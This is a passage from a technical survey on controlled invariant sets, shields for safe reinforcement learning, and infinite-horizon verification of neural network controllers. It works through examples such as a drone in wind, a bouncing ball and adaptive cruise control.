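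The cost version matters because value iteration, a standard method of optimal control, extends the horizon one step at a time in the same way. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2015) gives an example in which the state is a number x ≥ 0. At each step the controller either stops at a cost of 1, or continues at a cost of x and then increases x by any positive amount. Starting from x = 0, it can keep the total cost over any finite horizon arbitrarily small by choosing small enough increases. But x never decreases, so the total grows without limit if the controller never stops. The true optimal cost from x = 0 is therefore 1, while value iteration that starts with all costs set to zero gives 0 for that state at every round.

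### Why a fixed policy is immune, and finitely many actions suffice

If a state remains after every round of C, then for each k there is an action that leads into Cᵏ(S), but the action may depend on k. To stay safe forever, the controller needs a single action that leads into Cᵏ(S) for every k, and there may not be one.

A fixed policy leaves no choice of action. As shown earlier, the states that survive every round of F are then exactly νF, because any other state has a run that fails after finitely many steps. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, prove the same result, without further conditions on the sets, for linear systems whose matrices and disturbances can both vary from step to step.

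An infinite range of disturbances does not cause this problem either. Suppose the disturbance, not the controller, sets n in the countdown. The first round removes counter value 0, and the second removes the start state because the disturbance might set n to 0.

The gap also disappears if each state has only finitely many actions. Suppose state s is in Cᵏ(S) for every k, and for each k let aₖ be an action with Next(s, aₖ) ⊆ Cᵏ(S). By the pigeonhole principle, some action a equals aₖ for infinitely many k. So for any j, there is a k larger than j with aₖ = a. The sets shrink as k grows, so Next(s, a) ⊆ Cᵏ(S) ⊆ Cʲ(S). This holds for every j, so a leads into the intersection of all these sets. The intersection is therefore a controlled invariant set, however many states or disturbances there are.

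Bertsekas's compactness assumption extends this argument to infinitely many actions. A set in Euclidean space is compact if it is closed and bounded, and every infinite sequence in a compact set has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. Bertsekas assumes that, for all large enough k, the set of state-action pairs that can begin k safe steps is compact and not empty. The actions aₖ then have a limit point, and that one action works for every horizon. He concludes that the recursion converges to νC and that the k-step regions eventually fit inside any open set containing νC.

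The assumption holds if the safe set and the set of actions are closed and bounded, the dynamics are continuous, the disturbance is additive, and no k-step region is empty. The doubling system above meets these conditions. The countdown doesn't, because its actions are unbounded, and neither does Bertsekas's counterexample, because its dynamics are discontinuous.

Bertsekas points out that the assumption holds trivially in any solution on a digital computer, because the sets are finite. But if the countdown stores n as an unsigned 32-bit number, the recursion correctly removes the start state only after about 4.3 billion rounds. A controller that picks the largest number would still pass any practical test.

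*Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2022) gives the corresponding results for costs. Value iteration from below converges if every state has finitely many actions, or under a similar compactness condition. Without such a condition, convergence can fail when the controller must avoid something forever, but not when it maximises nonnegative rewards, because finite totals then approach the infinite one.

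### Holding an ellipsoid with a linear law

Even where the limit is correct, the sets in the recursion may be too complicated to compute. For linear systems, Bertsekas looked instead for a controlled invariant set that is an ellipsoid. In a simple version, the next state is Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, u is the action, w is the disturbance, and A and B are matrices, with A invertible. The actions and disturbances also lie in ellipsoids, given by uᵀNu ≤ 1 and wᵀQw ≤ 1.

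The ellipsoid xᵀKx ≤ 1 is a controlled invariant set if, for some number β between 0 and 1,

K = Aᵀ(M⁻¹ + BN⁻¹Bᵀ)⁻¹A + Ψ, with M⁻¹ = (1 − β)(K⁻¹ − Q⁻¹/β)

Here M and Ψ must be positive definite, the matrix counterpart of being positive numbers. M describes a smaller ellipsoid from which no disturbance can push the state out of the larger one. The equation for K ensures that, from anywhere in the larger ellipsoid, some action reaches the smaller one. It is a Riccati-type equation, a kind familiar from optimal control, and a computer can look for a solution by repeated substitution. The solution also provides the policy, which is linear:

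u = −(N + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMAx

In the doubling system, A = 2, B = 1, N = 1 and Q = 25. With K = 4, which gives the interval |x| ≤ 0.5, and β = 0.4, M⁻¹ is 0.09 and the equation holds with Ψ ≈ 0.33. The control law is u ≈ −1.83x. At x = 0.5, the action is about −0.92, which is within the limit, and the next state is at most about 0.28.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In this example they can prove intervals safe only up to a half-width of about 0.53, although the law u = −1.25x keeps the state inside the interval of half-width 0.8. Bertsekas shows that suitable ellipsoids exist whenever some linear law would bring the undisturbed system back to zero, provided the permitted actions are large enough.

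If the ellipsoid also lies inside the safe set, the proof of safety forever is complete, and it does not require computing νC.

### When the recursion stops

Later researchers studied νC under several names. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, call it the maximal robust controlled invariant set and list the alternatives "infinite reachable set" and "discriminating kernel". The last term comes from viability theory, where a *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one trajectory stays within the constraints forever. A discriminating kernel is the equivalent for systems with an opposing disturbance.

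If two successive sets in the recursion are equal, that set is νC and the computation can stop. Rungger and Tabuada describe a large class of linear systems in which this always happens. These systems have no disturbance, their actions could steer the state anywhere if unconstrained, and their constraints are finite unions of boxes in suitable coordinates. With general polytopes (shapes with flat faces) in place of boxes, the recursion may go on forever. In Rungger and Tabuada's two-dimensional example with a disturbance, one coordinate must be at least 26. Successive rounds raise this bound to about 26.33, then 26.44, and so on towards 26.5, but the bound never reaches 26.5.

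More is known about fixed linear closed loops. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (2019) traces conditions for finite convergence back to Gilbert and Tan in 1991. Wang and Axehill give an explicit bound on the number of rounds for stable systems with bounded disturbances. Their bound requires an invariant set that lies inside the safe set with some margin, and at least one bounded set in the recursion. Obstacles make the problem harder because a safe set with a hole in it is not convex. The 2019 paper describes exact computation for general non-convex constraints as unsolved, even for linear systems.

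### Any controlled invariant set will do

Stopping the recursion early gives a set that is too large. Rungger and Tabuada warn that such a set is generally not controlled invariant, so it gives no policy that is safe forever. After three rounds, the doubling system's interval still includes 0.9, a state from which no controller can keep the system safe for a fourth step.

A controlled invariant set smaller than νC can be enough, as long as it contains the start states. By coinduction, every controlled invariant set lies inside νC, and *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) notes that any of them gives a policy, which in each state takes an action that keeps the system in the set.

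One way to find such a set is to run the recursion with a disturbance slightly larger than the real one. Rungger and Tabuada prove that if the disturbance is enlarged by a margin ρ in every direction, then after finitely many rounds two successive sets differ by no more than ρ, and the later one is controlled invariant for the real system. With ρ = 0.1, the half-widths in the doubling system are 2, 1.35, 1.025, 0.8625 and 0.78125. The last two differ by less than 0.1, so the computation stops there. The final set is only slightly smaller than the largest one in which a controller can keep the state forever. If ρ is too large, the method may return the empty set, which proves nothing.

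Another way is to start from a small controlled invariant set and enlarge it. If X ⊆ C(X), monotonicity gives C(X) ⊆ C(C(X)), so each application of C produces a controlled invariant set at least as large as the last. In the doubling system, the interval |x| ≤ 0.2 grows to 0.5, then 0.65, then 0.725. You can stop after any round and use the result. The growth may stall before it reaches νC, in which case the policy has to exclude some start states that a better proof would have allowed.

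## A shield for a drone on a grid and for a bouncing ball

In most states of a controlled invariant set, more than one action keeps the system inside, and the safety proof holds whichever of them the controller takes. A *shield* is a component that lets a learned policy choose among these actions. It stores a controlled invariant set, blocks or replaces any action that could lead out of it, and allows all others. The policy can then be a neural network that nobody has analysed, and it can still be learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, explains the idea with a delivery drone that has to avoid buildings in the wind.

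### The drone's game against the wind

The drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F. Its state is the cell it is in. At each step it picks a direction, but wind from the southwest may push it off course. If it picks north in cell 4A, it arrives either in 4B, as intended, or in 5B, to the northeast. If it picks east, it arrives in 5A or 5B. A building stands on 5A and 5B, so the drone collides if it enters either cell.

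The full model gives each gust a probability. To get an absolute guarantee, Könighofer and colleagues drop the probabilities and imagine an opponent who controls the wind, much like Nature in the work of Bertsekas and Rhodes. The result is a two-player *safety game*. In each round the drone picks an action, and the opponent then picks one of that action's possible outcomes. The drone wins if it never enters an unsafe state; otherwise the opponent wins. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the drone can win however the opponent plays.

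The winning region is νC, the largest controlled invariant set from the previous section. C(X), called the *controllable predecessor* in work on games, is the set of safe states in which some action keeps every outcome in X. Because the drone has only a few actions and the map has only 36 cells, the recursion reaches νC after finitely many rounds.

Computing the safe set requires rules for the whole map, so we assume the building fills cells 5A to 5D. The drone chooses between north and east, and the wind can turn either move into a move northeast. Once the drone reaches the top row or the right-hand column, it can land and stay there. Under these rules, 32 cells are safe.

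In the first round, 4A drops out because both of its actions can end in 5B. 4B and 4C also drop out because the wind can push the drone from them into 5C and 5D, respectively. 4D stays because going north leads only to 4E or 5E. In the second round, 3A and 3B drop out because the wind can push the drone into 4B and 4C, respectively. In the third round, 2A drops out because the drone can end up in 3B. The fourth round removes nothing, so the remaining 26 cells are the winning region.

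| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | land | land | land | land | land | land |
| E | N or E | N or E | N or E | N or E | N or E | land |
| D | N or E | N or E | N or E | N only | building | land |
| C | N or E | N or E | N only | lost (1) | building | land |
| B | N or E | N only | lost (2) | lost (1) | building | land |
| A | N only | lost (3) | lost (2) | lost (1) | building | land |

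The numbers in brackets give the round in which a cell dropped out. The review calls these cells *dangerous*, meaning that the drone has not crashed but the opponent can force it to. The table also contains the shield, which allows an action if all its outcomes are in the winning region. It forbids only moving east from 1A, 2B, 3C and 4D.

The ban on flying east from 1A shows why the computation has to run until nothing changes. The crash it prevents takes four moves, one east to 2A and then three gusts in a row that push the drone through 3B and 4C into 5D. A shield that checked only three moves ahead would allow the move east, and after that no shield could guarantee the drone's safety.

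Which cells are dangerous also depends on what the drone can do. If it could also fly west without being blown off course, it could back away from the building, and all 32 free cells would be in the winning region. Similarly, a car with better brakes can stop in time from more combinations of speed and distance.

Könighofer and colleagues describe the same computation in terms of the states to exclude. Their algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and keeps adding states from which the opponent can answer every action with a move into that set. The running time is proportional to the size of the game graph.

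### Why the shield is safe and blocks nothing it need not

Write W for the winning region. In a state s of W, the shield allows an action a exactly when Next(s, a) ⊆ W.

W is a fixed point of C, so each of its states has at least one allowed action, and the shield never leaves the policy without a move. In the closed loop where the policy may take any allowed action at any time, every possible next state of a state in W is also in W. Since W also contains only safe states, it is consistent for this closed loop, and by coinduction every run that starts in W is safe forever. The proof requires only that the policy pick allowed actions, so the policy may act at random, change after every training step, or have learned to aim for the building.

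The second claim is that the shield forbids an action only if it has to. If it forbids a in state s, some possible outcome t of that action lies outside W. Suppose some controller could keep the system safe forever from t. Let Y be the set of states the system might visit from t under this controller. Every state in Y is safe, and in each of them the controller at some point takes an action whose outcomes are all in Y. So Y is a controlled invariant set.

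But W is the largest controlled invariant set, so it contains Y and therefore t, which contradicts the choice of t. Hence no controller can guarantee safety from t, so no shield that allows a in s can guarantee safety either.

A largest controlled invariant set exists because the union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, like the union of consistent sets in the first section. An action that keeps the system inside one of the sets also keeps it inside their union. There is therefore a single most permissive shield. If two engineers prove two different sets of states safe, they can merge them and the result is still safe.

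The intersection of two controlled invariant sets, however, may not be controlled invariant. Suppose that the only actions in state s are a, which leads to x, and b, which leads to y, and that the system can stay in x or in y forever. Then {s, x} and {s, y} are both controlled invariant, but their intersection {s} is not, since both actions leave it. A shield against collisions and a shield against an empty battery may therefore each allow some action in a given state but have no allowed action in common. Guaranteeing both properties requires computing one shield for the intersection of the two safe sets.

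Both proofs are about the game, so "need not" means "need not against the worst opponent the model allows". A forbidden action may be harmless in every gust that actually occurs. The review also describes shields that tolerate a small probability of failure, which a later section covers. In one of its demonstrations, wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%. A shield that tolerated no risk over 20 steps made the drone fly all the way round a building, and the drone ended with a lower reward than under shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5%.

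### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, as versions of several common ones do. A *post-shield* replaces the chosen action if it is not allowed, so it works with any policy, including one that is already trained.

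The safety proof covers both, but they affect learning differently. A post-shield can make rewards misleading during training, because they result from the action the shield executed, not the one the policy chose. The policy may also come to rely on corrections. If choosing a forbidden action never has bad consequences, the final policy may often choose such actions, and the shield has to stay in place after training.

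Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared adding a shield after training with training under one, using a car that has to follow another car closely without hitting it. When they added a shield to a finished policy, the average cost was 11,371, and tuning the choice of replacement actions brought it down to 10,768 at best. A policy trained under the shield from the start reached 6,912. The first policy had probably learned to drive in a way that relied on forbidden actions, so the shield's corrections made it perform worse. They also tried the usual alternative to shielding, a penalty for unsafe events during training. Larger penalties reduced violations but did not guarantee that there were none.

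### The first experiments with learning agents

Supervisors that disable some of a system's actions have been part of control theory since the 1980s. In 2015, Bloem and others proposed shields for reactive systems, meaning systems that respond continually to inputs from their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) applied shields to reinforcement learning.

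The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre a second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in position for three seconds after it opens or closes. This last rule depends on the past, so the state must record how long ago the valve moved. The resulting game has 602 states.

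We can check the shield by hand. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, during which the level may rise by 6 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres, to keep the level below 100. Once the valve closes, it must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank may lose 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. A rule based only on whether the current level is safe would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, because that level is still within the limit.

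Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings:

- In a 9-by-9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15-by-9 grid it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds.
- A simulated car drove round a block in an image of 480 by 480 pixels, steered by a neural network with three hidden layers. The shield, which took 2 seconds to compute, received only one fact about the car, namely on which side a wall was less than 60 pixels away.
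- In the Atari game Seaquest, a network that saw only the screen had to bring a submarine up before its oxygen ran out, and was not allowed to surface early without having rescued a diver.
- For the water tank, computing the shield took less than a second.

No shielded agent broke a rule in any of these experiments, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. In the tank, agents learned equally good policies with and without a shield, but the shielded agents learned them much sooner. In Seaquest, shielding made no difference to the score.

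The proof already implies that there will be no violations wherever the model is right, so their absence from the experiments adds little. In the grid worlds the model was exact, and in Seaquest the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator, although the network had to work from the picture. The experiments were more useful for testing whether shields make learning worse, and mostly they did not. The shield's design did affect learning, however. In the 15-by-9 grid, the only agent to find the shortest route submitted three actions in order of preference and received no penalty when the shield rejected some of them.

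The proof that the shield interferes as little as possible takes into account that the model is simplified. For every action the shield forbids, the proof constructs an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. If the real environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won from then on, and the guarantee no longer holds. A later section deals with wrong models.

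### Tools and model sizes in 2026

For several years, hardly anyone outside formal verification used shields, partly because the software was hard to connect to the programs people use to train policies. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduces TempestPy, a Python library meant to make this easier. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a tolerated risk. The library computes the risk of every action in every state, assuming that the policy acts as safely as possible afterwards, and wraps the training environment so that the policy can choose only allowed actions. If the model includes an opponent and the tolerated risk is zero, the result is the shield described above.

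One of their tests puts an agent in a small grid world with an adversary that patrols a fixed route. The shield assumes the adversary may make the worst possible moves. Over five training runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept away from the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary properly, and the number of times it was caught kept rising until training stopped.

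Pranger and Könighofer generate the model for their own grid worlds automatically from the environment's definition. Anyone with a different environment has to write the model and a function that translates the policy's observations into the model's states. The guarantee depends on this function too, because if it gives the wrong position for the drone, the shield will look up the wrong list of actions. If the system ends up outside the winning region, the library falls back on the actions with the least risk.

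Könighofer and colleagues say the best methods can handle models with billions of states, but they expect real applications to need far more. TempestPy handles far fewer because it lists every state explicitly, which its developers say restricts it to small state spaces. The most effective remedy is to leave out of the model anything that doesn't affect safety. The drone's model can omit the temperature and the address on the package, even if the policy uses both.

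### A ball with infinitely many states

Listing states does not work when the state consists of real numbers. The standard example in this line of work is a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion. Its state is its height p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second, with upward positive. The ball keeps a random 85% to 97% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball downward, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The unsafe states are those in which the ball has practically come to rest, with p at most 0.01 and a speed of at most 1. Each hit is penalised, so learning favours policies that hit rarely.

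In this system, too, failure becomes unavoidable well before it happens. The ball's energy per kilogram is 9.81p + v²/2. It remains constant in flight, drops at every bounce and rises only when the player hits the ball. A ball at rest at 4 metres has an energy of 39.24. With any less, it cannot reach 4 metres, so the player can never hit it again and it must eventually stop. But it still hits the ground at up to 8.9 metres a second and may bounce another 14 to 72 times, depending on the random losses, before its speed falls to 1 metre a second.

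Brorholt and colleagues divide the plane of heights and velocities into small square cells and play the safety game on the cells. They draw an arrow from cell K to cell K′ for action a if a can take at least one state in K to a state in K′. A cell is safe if it contains only safe states. The recursion then runs as it did for the drone and ends with a set of winning cells, each with a list of allowed actions.

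The shield computed on the cells also works for the real ball. Suppose the ball is in state s, in a winning cell K, and the policy takes an allowed action that moves it to state s′, in cell K′. Then there is an arrow from K to K′ for this action. Because the action is allowed, all its arrows from K lead to winning cells, so K′ is a winning cell. The union of the winning cells is therefore a controlled invariant set for the real ball, even though it contains infinitely many states.

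The proof needs an arrow for every move the ball can make, so the set of successor cells must be an over-approximation. Extra arrows can only shrink the winning region, but even one missing arrow invalidates the proof, because the ball may then move to a cell that the recursion did not include as a successor.

A grid may yield no shield even when one exists. If one state in a cell can move to a losing cell under every action, the whole cell is lost. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. A point moves in circles round the centre of a square, where there is a round obstacle. The point is safe forever on any circle that misses the obstacle. But on a grid of 16 cells, each cell contains some state that moves to a cell already lost, so the recursion removes every cell.

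### What sampling loses

Finding every arrow is hard. For the ball, a computer can in principle decide exactly whether one cell leads to another, but the time may grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. For systems whose equations involve sines and cosines, the problem is undecidable in general. One alternative is a reachability tool, which calculates a region guaranteed to contain every possible next state. Brorholt and colleagues used one called JuliaReach. They also tried a quicker method, which simulates one step from each of a few evenly spaced states in each cell and draws arrows only to the cells where the simulations end.

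They tested the sampled shields by attaching each one to a policy that acts at random, which challenges a shield more than a policy that has learned to be careful, and running a million episodes. These are the results for the ball:

| Cell width | Successors from | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 × 2 samples per cell | 1 min 50 s | an unsafe run occurred |
| 0.02 | 4 × 4 samples per cell | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
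| 0.01 | 4 × 4 samples per cell | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | start state not in the winning region |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

In the first row, the theorem failed in practice because the game was missing arrows. The recursion worked correctly on that game, but it allowed an action from which the ball died. The fourth row shows the opposite error. With a coarser time step, JuliaReach's regions were so large that the opponent could win from the start state, although the result in the last row proves that a real opponent can't.

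For the sampled shields that passed, a million episodes without a failure show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most about 5 in a million per episode. Each episode lasts 120 seconds, or 1,200 decisions. The method starts from a greatest fixed point, which is a claim about all time, but this result is only a statistical bound over two minutes. It is the same kind of evidence as in the section on testing and has the same limits.

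Sampling can miss cells that a move can reach. With three samples per dimension, Brorholt and colleagues found that over 99% of randomly chosen moves ended in a cell that the sampling had found. The rest, up to 1%, followed arrows that were missing from the game. Most of these moves are probably harmless, because the ball ends up next to a cell that the game did consider and that has similar prospects. But the proof must cover every move, and the method does not keep the missing ones away from the edge of the winning region, where they matter.

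Their results for a voltage converter show the risk of relying on test runs. On the coarsest grid, two samples per dimension produced a shield that had no violations in any of its test episodes. Three or four samples per dimension on the same grid added arrows that removed the start state from the winning region. The first shield therefore existed only because the game was missing arrows, which the test did not reveal. That shield may still be safe, because the coarse grid makes the opponent too strong, but neither the test nor the game can determine whether it is.

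*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates the sampling. For the ball, it used 1.43 million cells and computed the shield in 218 seconds. It then merged neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into 2,972 rectangles, few enough to store on a small embedded device. Without a shield, the best way to minimise hits is never to hit the ball, and that policy failed in all 10,000 test runs. A policy that learned under the shield needed about 35 hits in 120 seconds and failed in none of 10,000 runs, so its failure probability is below about 1 in 1,900 with 99% confidence.

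The tool adds a second gap. Its grid covers a limited range of speeds, and a hard hit can make the ball too fast for it. The tool sends all such moves to one extra cell that leads only back to itself, and the user decides whether that cell counts as safe. In the worked example, it counts as safe, but a real ball comes back down, possibly into a losing cell, and the game doesn't include that return. If the user counts the extra cell as unsafe, the shield forbids hits that would make the ball too fast, which closes the gap.

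### Better coordinates

Most of the grid's cells are needed only because height and velocity are a poor choice of coordinates. A cell 0.02 wide in each direction contains states whose energies differ by about 0.3, and after each step the opponent may continue from the one with the least energy. A flight that peaks at 4 metres takes about 18 steps, so the ball can lose up to about 5 units of energy that no real ball would lose in flight, compared with the 2 to 11 units it loses at a real bounce. With cells ten times as wide, these artificial losses would exceed the ball's total energy, and the opponent would win from every cell.

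Brorholt and colleagues (2024) replace the ball's height with its energy and keep velocity as the other coordinate. The energy does not change in flight, so every arrow stays in the same energy band and the imaginary losses no longer build up from step to step. They prove that a shield computed in the new coordinates is also safe in the old ones, provided again that the arrows cover every real move.

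| System | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The new coordinates must still determine what happens next. Energy and height do not, because a ball with a given energy and height may be rising or falling. With these coordinates, the recursion marks every cell as lost. For the satellite, which circles a centre, the right coordinates are angle and distance.

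For the pole on the cart, the researchers saw no obvious conserved quantity to use, so they looked for coordinates by experiment. On a coarse grid of 400 cells in the original coordinates, the full recursion left no safe cells. They stopped it after three rounds, which gave a set that is safe for only three steps, and used its outline as a rough guess at the true boundary. Then they fitted a cubic curve to the outline and measured the pole's angular velocity from that curve instead of from zero. On a new grid of 400 cells in these coordinates, the full recursion produced a shield. Choosing coordinates from the three-step set does not weaken the shield's guarantee, because the final recursion is valid however the coordinates were chosen.

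These times are for sampled arrows, so the 1.3-second shield for the ball has no proof. But the smaller grid makes a proof more practical. JuliaReach took 41 hours for 3.6 million cells, or about 0.04 seconds per cell. At that rate, 650 cells would take less than half a minute, although the successors of larger cells with curved edges are harder to enclose tightly.

Good coordinates are also the most promising way to handle systems with more variables. With 1,000 divisions per variable, a grid for three variables has a billion cells, and one for six has a billion billion. In the 2023 experiments, the shield that took the longest to compute was for an oil pump, which had more variables than the other systems and a grid of about 1.1 million cells. Even with sampling, computing it took 5 hours and 23 minutes.

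## A neural cruise controller proved safe for unlimited time

A shield has to stay attached to the policy for as long as the system runs. The alternative is to train a network without restrictions, freeze it, and prove that the closed loop is safe without a shield. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) describe their method as the first to do this over unlimited time for neural networks controlling dynamical systems. Since the policy is fixed, the relevant function is again F from the first section.

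### Two cars and a small network

The main example is adaptive cruise control. A lead car drives on a straight road at a constant 28 m/s (about 100 km/h), and a second car, called ego, follows it. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network sets ego's acceleration to plus or minus 1 m/s², with no option to hold the speed. The state consists of each car's position, speed and acceleration, but the network receives only the gap between the cars and ego's speed. A state is unsafe if the gap is zero or less.

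The gap in metres is d, and ego's speed is v. In one step, d becomes d + 0.1 × (28 − v), and v rises or falls by 0.1.

An agent that always brakes will not crash if it starts with enough room, but it falls further and further behind. Bacci and colleagues used two rewards. The simple one gives a point for every step without a crash. The complex one also subtracts 0.02 times the squared difference between the gap and a target distance. The network has two hidden layers, each with 64 ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It has one output per action, and the agent takes the action with the larger output. Training episodes last at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving.

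### Following sets until they close

The method starts from the set X₀ of start states and computes a sequence of sets X₁, X₂, and so on. Each Xₜ₊₁ over-approximates the states that the closed loop can reach in one step from Xₜ. If one of these sets contains an unsafe state, the algorithm stops without an answer, because the system may never reach that state. If the newest set Xₖ lies entirely inside the union of the earlier ones, the algorithm stops and returns "safe".

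To see why this is correct, let U be the union of X₀ to Xₖ₋₁. It meets the three conditions for an invariant:

- U contains every start state, because X₀ is part of it.
- No step leads out of U. A state in U belongs to some Xₜ with t < k, so its next states are in Xₜ₊₁. If t + 1 < k, this set is part of U by definition. If t + 1 = k, it is Xₖ, which the algorithm has just found to lie inside U.
- U contains only safe states, because the algorithm has checked every set.

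U lies inside νF by coinduction, so every run from X₀ stays safe forever. In the ten-state system with start state 0, the sets are {0}, {1}, {2} and then {0} again, so the algorithm stops at k = 3 with U = {0, 1, 2}.

The search runs forward from the start states, whereas the recursions for shields shrink the safe set from outside. The search may go on forever even if the system is safe. Suppose the state is a number that starts between 1 and 2 and halves at every step. The next sets are the intervals from 0.5 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.5, and so on, and none of them lies inside the earlier ones. The interval from 0 to 2 is an invariant, but the algorithm never finds it because its sets are too exact. To finish, the algorithm needs sets coarse enough that a later one lies inside the earlier ones, but fine enough to avoid the unsafe states.

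### Encoding the network

Bacci and colleagues control this coarseness with a *template*, a list of directions fixed in advance. Every polyhedron in the computation has faces perpendicular to these directions, and only the positions of the faces change from step to step. To place a face, the algorithm must find how far the next states extend in its direction. For a direction that measures the gap, for example, this is the largest gap the cars can have after one step.

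This is an optimisation problem whose constraints describe a single step. The state lies in the current polyhedron, the network receives the observation and picks a certain action, and the dynamics give the next state. For the two cars, everything except the network is linear. The network needs a trick. Let w be the weighted input of a ReLU neuron and z its output. Introduce a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M, and require

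0 ≤ z − w ≤ M·b and 0 ≤ z ≤ M·(1 − b)

If b = 0, the first condition forces z = w and the second requires z to be at least zero. If b = 1, the second condition forces z = 0 and the first requires w to be at most zero. The conditions can therefore be met exactly when z is the larger of w and 0, provided M is larger than any value that can occur in the network. The choice of action adds one more linear condition, that the chosen action's output is at least as large as the other action's.

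The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers handle such programs, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of whole-number variables. Here there are 128, one per neuron, so in principle there are 2¹²⁸ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and a solver has to rule out most of them in large groups.

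Suppose the current set contains all gaps from 12 to 14 metres and all speeds from 29 to 29.5 metres a second, and the network brakes when the gap is below 13 metres and accelerates otherwise. The algorithm treats the two actions separately and gets two new sets:

| Action | Next gap (m) | Next speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 11.85 to 12.9 | 28.9 to 29.4 |
| Accelerate | 12.85 to 13.9 | 29.1 to 29.6 |

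The first set includes a gap of 12.9 metres at a speed of 29.4, which is not a possible outcome. A car that brakes to 29.4 was going at 29.5, so its gap is at most 12.85 metres. Such extra states accumulate over many steps. The number of polyhedra can also double at each step, though the algorithm drops any that others already cover.

For comparison, Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler method that analyses the network on its own. They computed the range of observations for which the network might choose each action, then used these ranges in place of the network. This method failed for every agent, either by reaching unsafe states or by running out of time. It probably failed because a sensible controller's action depends on the gap and the speed together. At a gap of 20 metres, it may brake if ego is fast and accelerate if ego is slow. Separate ranges for gap and speed can't express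 this, so the simplified model lets ego accelerate in states where the real network would brake.

### Why rectangles and octagons fail

The simplest template bounds each variable separately, which gives rectangles, or boxes in higher dimensions. Suppose the lead car's start positions span 10 metres, and the network has brought ego to exactly 10 metres behind it in every run. At some moment the lead car is between 1,000 and 1,010 metres along the road, so ego is between 990 and 1,000. The rectangle records these two ranges but not which positions occur together, so it includes a state with both cars at 1,000 metres, which is a crash. The rectangles for a trained network also spread until they reached a gap of zero.

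Octagons also bound the sum and difference of each pair of variables. The gap is one of these differences, so octagons avoid the false crash. But they still bound the lead car's position, which increases by 2.8 metres at every step. Each new set contains a position further along the road than any before, so it never lies inside the union of the earlier sets. The computation therefore never terminates, even if the gap has settled.

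The template that works bounds only four quantities from above and below: the ego car's acceleration, the lead car's speed, the difference in speed, and the gap. Each polyhedron therefore extends along the entire road. The proof doesn't need to track where on the road the cars are, because their location doesn't affect the next gap, the next speed or the network's choice. Once the four quantities return to values already covered, the new polyhedra lie inside earlier ones, even if the cars are kilometres further on.

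Choosing these directions requires knowledge of the system, as with the energy coordinate for the bouncing ball. But one template worked for all the agents trained on a given system, and a bad choice at worst leaves the safety question unanswered rather than producing a false proof.

### Three systems and 39 agents

Bacci and colleagues tested the method on two other systems. One is a bouncing ball like that of the previous section, except that it keeps exactly 90% of its speed at each bounce. The networks trained for it have two layers of 32 neurons. The other is cart-pole, a standard benchmark in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright. They trained six cart-pole agents, using three rewards and two step lengths, and tried to verify each agent at both step lengths.

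Because the cart-pole equations are nonlinear, the algorithm divides the possible angles and angular velocities into small cells and computes, for each cell, an interval guaranteed to contain the result. The grids used for shields are similar but rely on samples instead of guaranteed bounds. The template is an octagon in angle and angular velocity only. The benchmark normally limits the cart's position, but Bacci and colleagues removed this limit, so their proofs cover the pole but not whether the cart stays on its track.

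Each attempt had a limit of 300 seconds. The averages in the table are for the successful attempts.

| System | Agents proved safe | Steps until the sets closed | Polyhedra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball, octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact observations | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
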